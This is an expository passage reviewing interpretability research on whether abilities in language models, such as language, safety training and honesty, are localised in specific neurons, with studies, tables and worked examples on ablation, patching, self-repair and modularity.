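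These neurons may have more to do with reading and writing a language than with understanding it. Most are in the first and last few layers. With the Chinese neurons silenced, the model's reply to a question about climbing Everest was still on topic, but it mixed English with traditional Chinese characters, although the question used simplified ones. This fits the conclusion of *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which uses the same entropy measure.

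Tang and colleagues found only 836 neurons for English, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) reports the same pattern in other models and suggests that they use more widely distributed features for English because it dominates the training text. If so, the abilities a model has been trained on most may be the hardest to localise.

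Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, tested the language neurons of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. Silencing neurons chosen by entropy changed accuracy by about one point at most. Multiple-choice answers require almost no writing, which may be why these neurons mattered little. Le and Li then chose neurons by their estimated contribution to the model's output, as the studies of truth neurons and knowledge neurons do. Silencing the Vietnamese set lowered accuracy by 14.9 points in Vietnamese and 10.6 in English. Silencing the English set lowered it by 11.0 points in English and 9.1 in Vietnamese.

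Silencing each of these sets did the most harm to its own language, but the differences are small. English was tested with exam questions and Vietnamese with reading comprehension, so the results may partly reflect the type of task. The Chinese set is even weaker evidence for separate modules, because silencing it lowered Chinese accuracy by 1.6 points, about half as much as silencing random neurons did.

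### Safety neurons

Safety training is closer to honesty than language is, because it also changes which of several possible answers a model gives. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, for the neurons involved. They first taught each model to follow instructions, then used pairs of replies to teach it to favour the safer one, a method called preference training. The training only rescaled activations in the MLP layers, leaving the original weights unchanged, so each neuron kept the same output column.

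The researchers ran the models from before and after preference training on the same text and ranked neurons by how much their activations differed. They then patched the top 20,000 neurons (2.9% to 5.7% of the total, depending on the model) by copying their activations from the safety-trained model into the earlier one at every token. The table shows the average harm score a separate model gave the replies, where lower is safer.

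| Model | Before preference training | Before, with neurons patched | After preference training | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral 7B | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma 7B | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

Chen and colleagues report recovering over 90% of the trained models' safety. That figure compares the safety scores themselves, and Gemma's figure is lower when measured as a share of the improvement from training. Patching the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no such effect, but this control is weaker than it looks because the selected neurons were chosen for having changed most. A fairer control would patch enough other neurons to change activations by the same amount.

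The sets of safety neurons found in five training runs with different random seeds overlapped by more than 95%, whereas repeated searches for H-Neurons often share only about two-thirds of their neurons. But some of the top safety neurons in Llama 2 promote words about food, and others promote conjunctions or closing brackets, rather than words related to safety. Patching also made the models safer before they had learned to follow instructions, so Chen and colleagues conclude that safety training uses neurons that already exist. *When Safety Routing Breaks* later supported a similar view by showing that lost refusals can be restored with little retraining.

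However, the safety neurons also affect helpfulness, so they are not a separate module. When Chen and colleagues trained the models to be helpful instead of safe, about 15,000 of the same neurons were among those that changed most. Copying these neurons' activations from the helpful Llama 2 into the safe one raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 points but also raised its harm score by 9.7. Copying them from the safe model into the helpful one lowered its harm score by 12.9 points and its helpfulness score by 3.5. Mistral and Gemma changed in the same directions. The two kinds of training seem to use many of the same neurons but require different activations from them. Chen and colleagues suggest that this explains why making a model safer often makes it less helpful.

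The trade-off may also have a simpler explanation, because the researchers measured both safety and helpfulness on prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, where a refusal is safe but not very helpful. Any neurons that affect how readily the model answers would change both scores. The neurons changed by training for reasoning or information extraction were much less similar to the safety neurons, so the overlap with helpfulness is not just a result of every kind of training changing the same neurons.

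### Separate abilities in shared neurons

Two abilities can be separable even if they share all their neurons. Suppose a model keeps track of one number for each ability, a and b, and stores them in two neurons as

neuron 1 = a + b

neuron 2 = a − b

A later layer can recover a by averaging the two activations and b by halving their difference. If a is 3 and b is 1, the activations are 4 and 2. Silencing neuron 1 changes them to 0 and 2, so the later layer gets both numbers wrong, with a = 1 and b = −1. A researcher can instead remove b alone by editing along a direction, which changes both activations to 3, so the later layer still gets a = 3.

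Saha and colleagues looked for such directions in small networks trained on simple cognitive tasks. They trained a linear map to sort a network's activations into separate groups of directions for two abilities, then removed one group at a time. One pair of tasks required the network to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus and to judge which of two stimuli was stronger. In one type of network, choosing individual neurons gave a double dissociation score of 0.00, while the linear map gave 0.47. Another type scored 0.59 even with individual neurons, so the outcome depends on the network's design.

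Saha and colleagues also separated grammar from meaning in language models. They checked whether sentences with similar activations in the "grammar" directions had the same structure, and whether those with similar activations in the "meaning" directions were paraphrases. On a scale where 1 is perfect selectivity, individual neurons in a small model scored 0.33 for grammar and 0.16 for meaning, while the linear map scored 0.94 and 0.66. They did not remove these directions from the models, so the result shows that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the model's abilities depend on them separately.

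Honesty could still be a separate module even if its neurons have several roles. A developer might be able to change honesty along a direction without affecting the other abilities that use the same neurons.

### Units that the whole model needs

Another mistake is to interpret general damage as the loss of a separate module. Qin and colleagues, who found that silencing 3 to 45 units makes a model useless, give an example from a 70B model that DeepSeek trained from Llama. They asked it for the capital of France and silenced three units one after another. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one unit silenced, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with all three. The damaged model also answers questions about Shakespeare, Brazil and simple arithmetic with strings of backslashes, but anyone who tested only the question about France might conclude that the three units store its capital.

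Silencing random neurons as a control does not reveal this error, because random sets almost always miss these units. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports similar collapses in models that process both images and text, and finds that silencing the same number of random neurons has almost no effect.

The danger is greater when the aim is to reduce a bad behaviour. A model that outputs only backslashes never flatters a user or invents a date, so its rates of sycophancy and hallucination fall to zero, just as they would if the model had been fixed perfectly.

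Most of these critical units are not neurons, but Qin and colleagues also silenced outputs of W_up and W_gate, which in these models amounts to silencing neurons. Silencing the ten neurons most sensitive to input noise raised perplexity from 18 to 74 in Llama 3.2 1B, but only from 13.5 to 16.5 in the 3B version. Silencing ten neurons can therefore noticeably damage a small model's general performance without making it collapse.

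### Self-repair

Silencing can also make a part look less important than it is. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer, a later layer often made up for part of the lost effect. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might therefore train a network to compensate for missing parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

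Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later parts do not switch on in response to damage. They were already working against the earlier part, and silencing it removes what they were opposing. The researchers gave four chat models true and false versions of the same statement and varied the activation of an earlier neuron between its values on the two versions. They describe the contribution of a later part as a straight line:

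contribution = own + γλ

λ is 1 when the earlier neuron has its normal activation, −1 when it has its activation from the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between the two. "Own" is what the later part contributes regardless of the earlier neuron, and γ is negative if the later part opposes that neuron.

Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. The later part normally contributes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0 to the score for the right answer. If a researcher sets λ to 0, its contribution rises to 0.5. If the earlier neuron was contributing 4 points, the score loses those 4 points but regains 1.5, so the researcher measures a drop of only 2.5.

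Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later parts, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 opposed the earlier neuron and 16 reinforced it. The researchers tested only parts that promote or suppress words about truth, so opposition may be less common elsewhere. Their evidence from chat models comes from a single true-or-false task.

The same experiment provides some of the strongest evidence for localisation in individual neurons. In Llama 3 8B, a single neuron accounted for 53% of the model's preference for the right verdict over the wrong one. In the other three models, a pair of neurons accounted for 54% to 57%. But the neuron in Llama promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false", so it may only help express a verdict computed elsewhere in the model. Even when Ahmad and colleagues replaced these neurons' activations with those from the opposite statement, the models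 still preferred the right verdict on average.

Backups also explain why a neuron can be necessary or sufficient for a behaviour without being both. Suppose neurons A and B each have an activation of 1, and a model says "I don't know" when the sum of their activations reaches a threshold and guesses otherwise.

| Silenced | Sum | Reply if the threshold is 1 | Reply if the threshold is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
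| Neither | 2 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| A | 1 | "I don't know" | A guess |
| B | 1 | "I don't know" | A guess |
| Both | 0 | A guess | A guess |

With a threshold of 1, either neuron is enough on its own, so a researcher who silenced them one at a time would see no change and might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. With a threshold of 2, both neurons are needed.

Qin and colleagues' critical units are an example of the first kind. In two small Llama models, silencing all four units caused a collapse, but leaving any one of them active was enough to prevent it. So the fact that silencing H-Neurons did not change factual accuracy is only weak evidence that they play no part in it. Similarly, *Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports that models sometimes kept replying in English, Spanish or French after the neurons for those languages were silenced.

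### The case for modules and the case against

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) made an early argument for modules in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*. They studied seven classification tasks in RoBERTa, an early transformer, and ranked neurons by how well each alone predicted the right label. On two sets of film reviews, the best neuron was right about 92% of the time, about as often as the whole model. Adding noise to the top neurons for a task reduced accuracy more than adding it to random ones. Accuracy also fell more when the noise was added to neurons chosen for a similar task than to neurons chosen for a different kind of task.

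*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* provides the strongest evidence so far. It covers 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers found the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attributions, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then ran the model on a different task and gave these neurons the activations they would have had on a version of the problem with a different answer. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

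| Source of the neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Every domain's neurons mattered most for that domain, as a double dissociation requires. Silencing the neurons gave similar results. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the finer divisions reflect more than the vocabulary of the problems. However, the researchers calculated attributions only at the last token before the answer, so some neurons may be specific to a type of answer, such as a number or an emotion, rather than to a type of reasoning.

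The paper also explains why modules might develop. Predicting the end of a detective novel can require logic, an understanding of people's motives and some physics together. If the same neurons handled all of these, the calculations could interfere with one another, and an update during training that improved the model's logic might damage its understanding of motives. Separate neurons would reduce both problems.

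Proponents of distributed organisation argue that sharing neurons is efficient and makes a network more robust. Many tasks need a neuron that promotes "No", and a model with several routes to an answer can still reach it if one fails. The figures from the same 46 tasks provide some support. Two tasks in the same domain had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.129, meaning they shared only about 23% of their top neurons. Tasks in different domains shared about 6%, far more than the 0.1% expected from random sets. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) finds evidence for both views. Circuits for particular language functions could be isolated, but damaging them caused highly entangled impairments.

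Evidence about honesty points more towards a behaviour distributed across many neurons than towards a separate module. Large random sets of neurons can detect false answers about as well as selected ones, and restoring random rows of weights recovered much of the honesty that HCNR did when combined with HCNR's compensation step. Neither result is a direct test for a module, because many parts of a model can carry or influence a signal that only a few normally use.

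None of the 46 tasks measures honesty, and broad modules for language or reasoning would not imply a module for honesty. A model might judge the limits of its knowledge separately in each domain, which would fit the finding that Vaddi and Vaddi's detectors transfer poorly. To test this, researchers could choose one set of neurons for admitting ignorance about history and another for admitting ignorance about medicine, then silence each set in turn. Each time, they would need to measure both behaviours and the model's accuracy on questions it can answer. If either set reduced admissions of ignorance in both subjects without changing accuracy, that would be evidence for a general honesty module. If each set affected only its own subject, the model would have at least two separate mechanisms for admitting ignorance.
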